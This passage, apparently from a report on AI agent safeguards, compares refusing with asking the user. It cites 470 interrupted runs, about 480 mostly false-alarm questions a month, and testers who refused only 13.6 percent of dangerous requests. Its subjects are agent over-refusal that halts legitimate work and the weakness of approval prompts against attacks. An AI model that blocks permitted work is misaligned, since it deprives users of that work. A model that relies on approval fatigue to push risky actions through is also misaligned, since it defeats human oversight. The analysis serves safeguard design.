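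Asking the user instead of refusing would prevent most of the company's 470 interrupted runs, but it would send about 480 questions a month to people who have learned that nearly all of them are false alarms. If those people refused dangerous requests 13.6 percent of the time, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would stop only one or two of the ten attacks.
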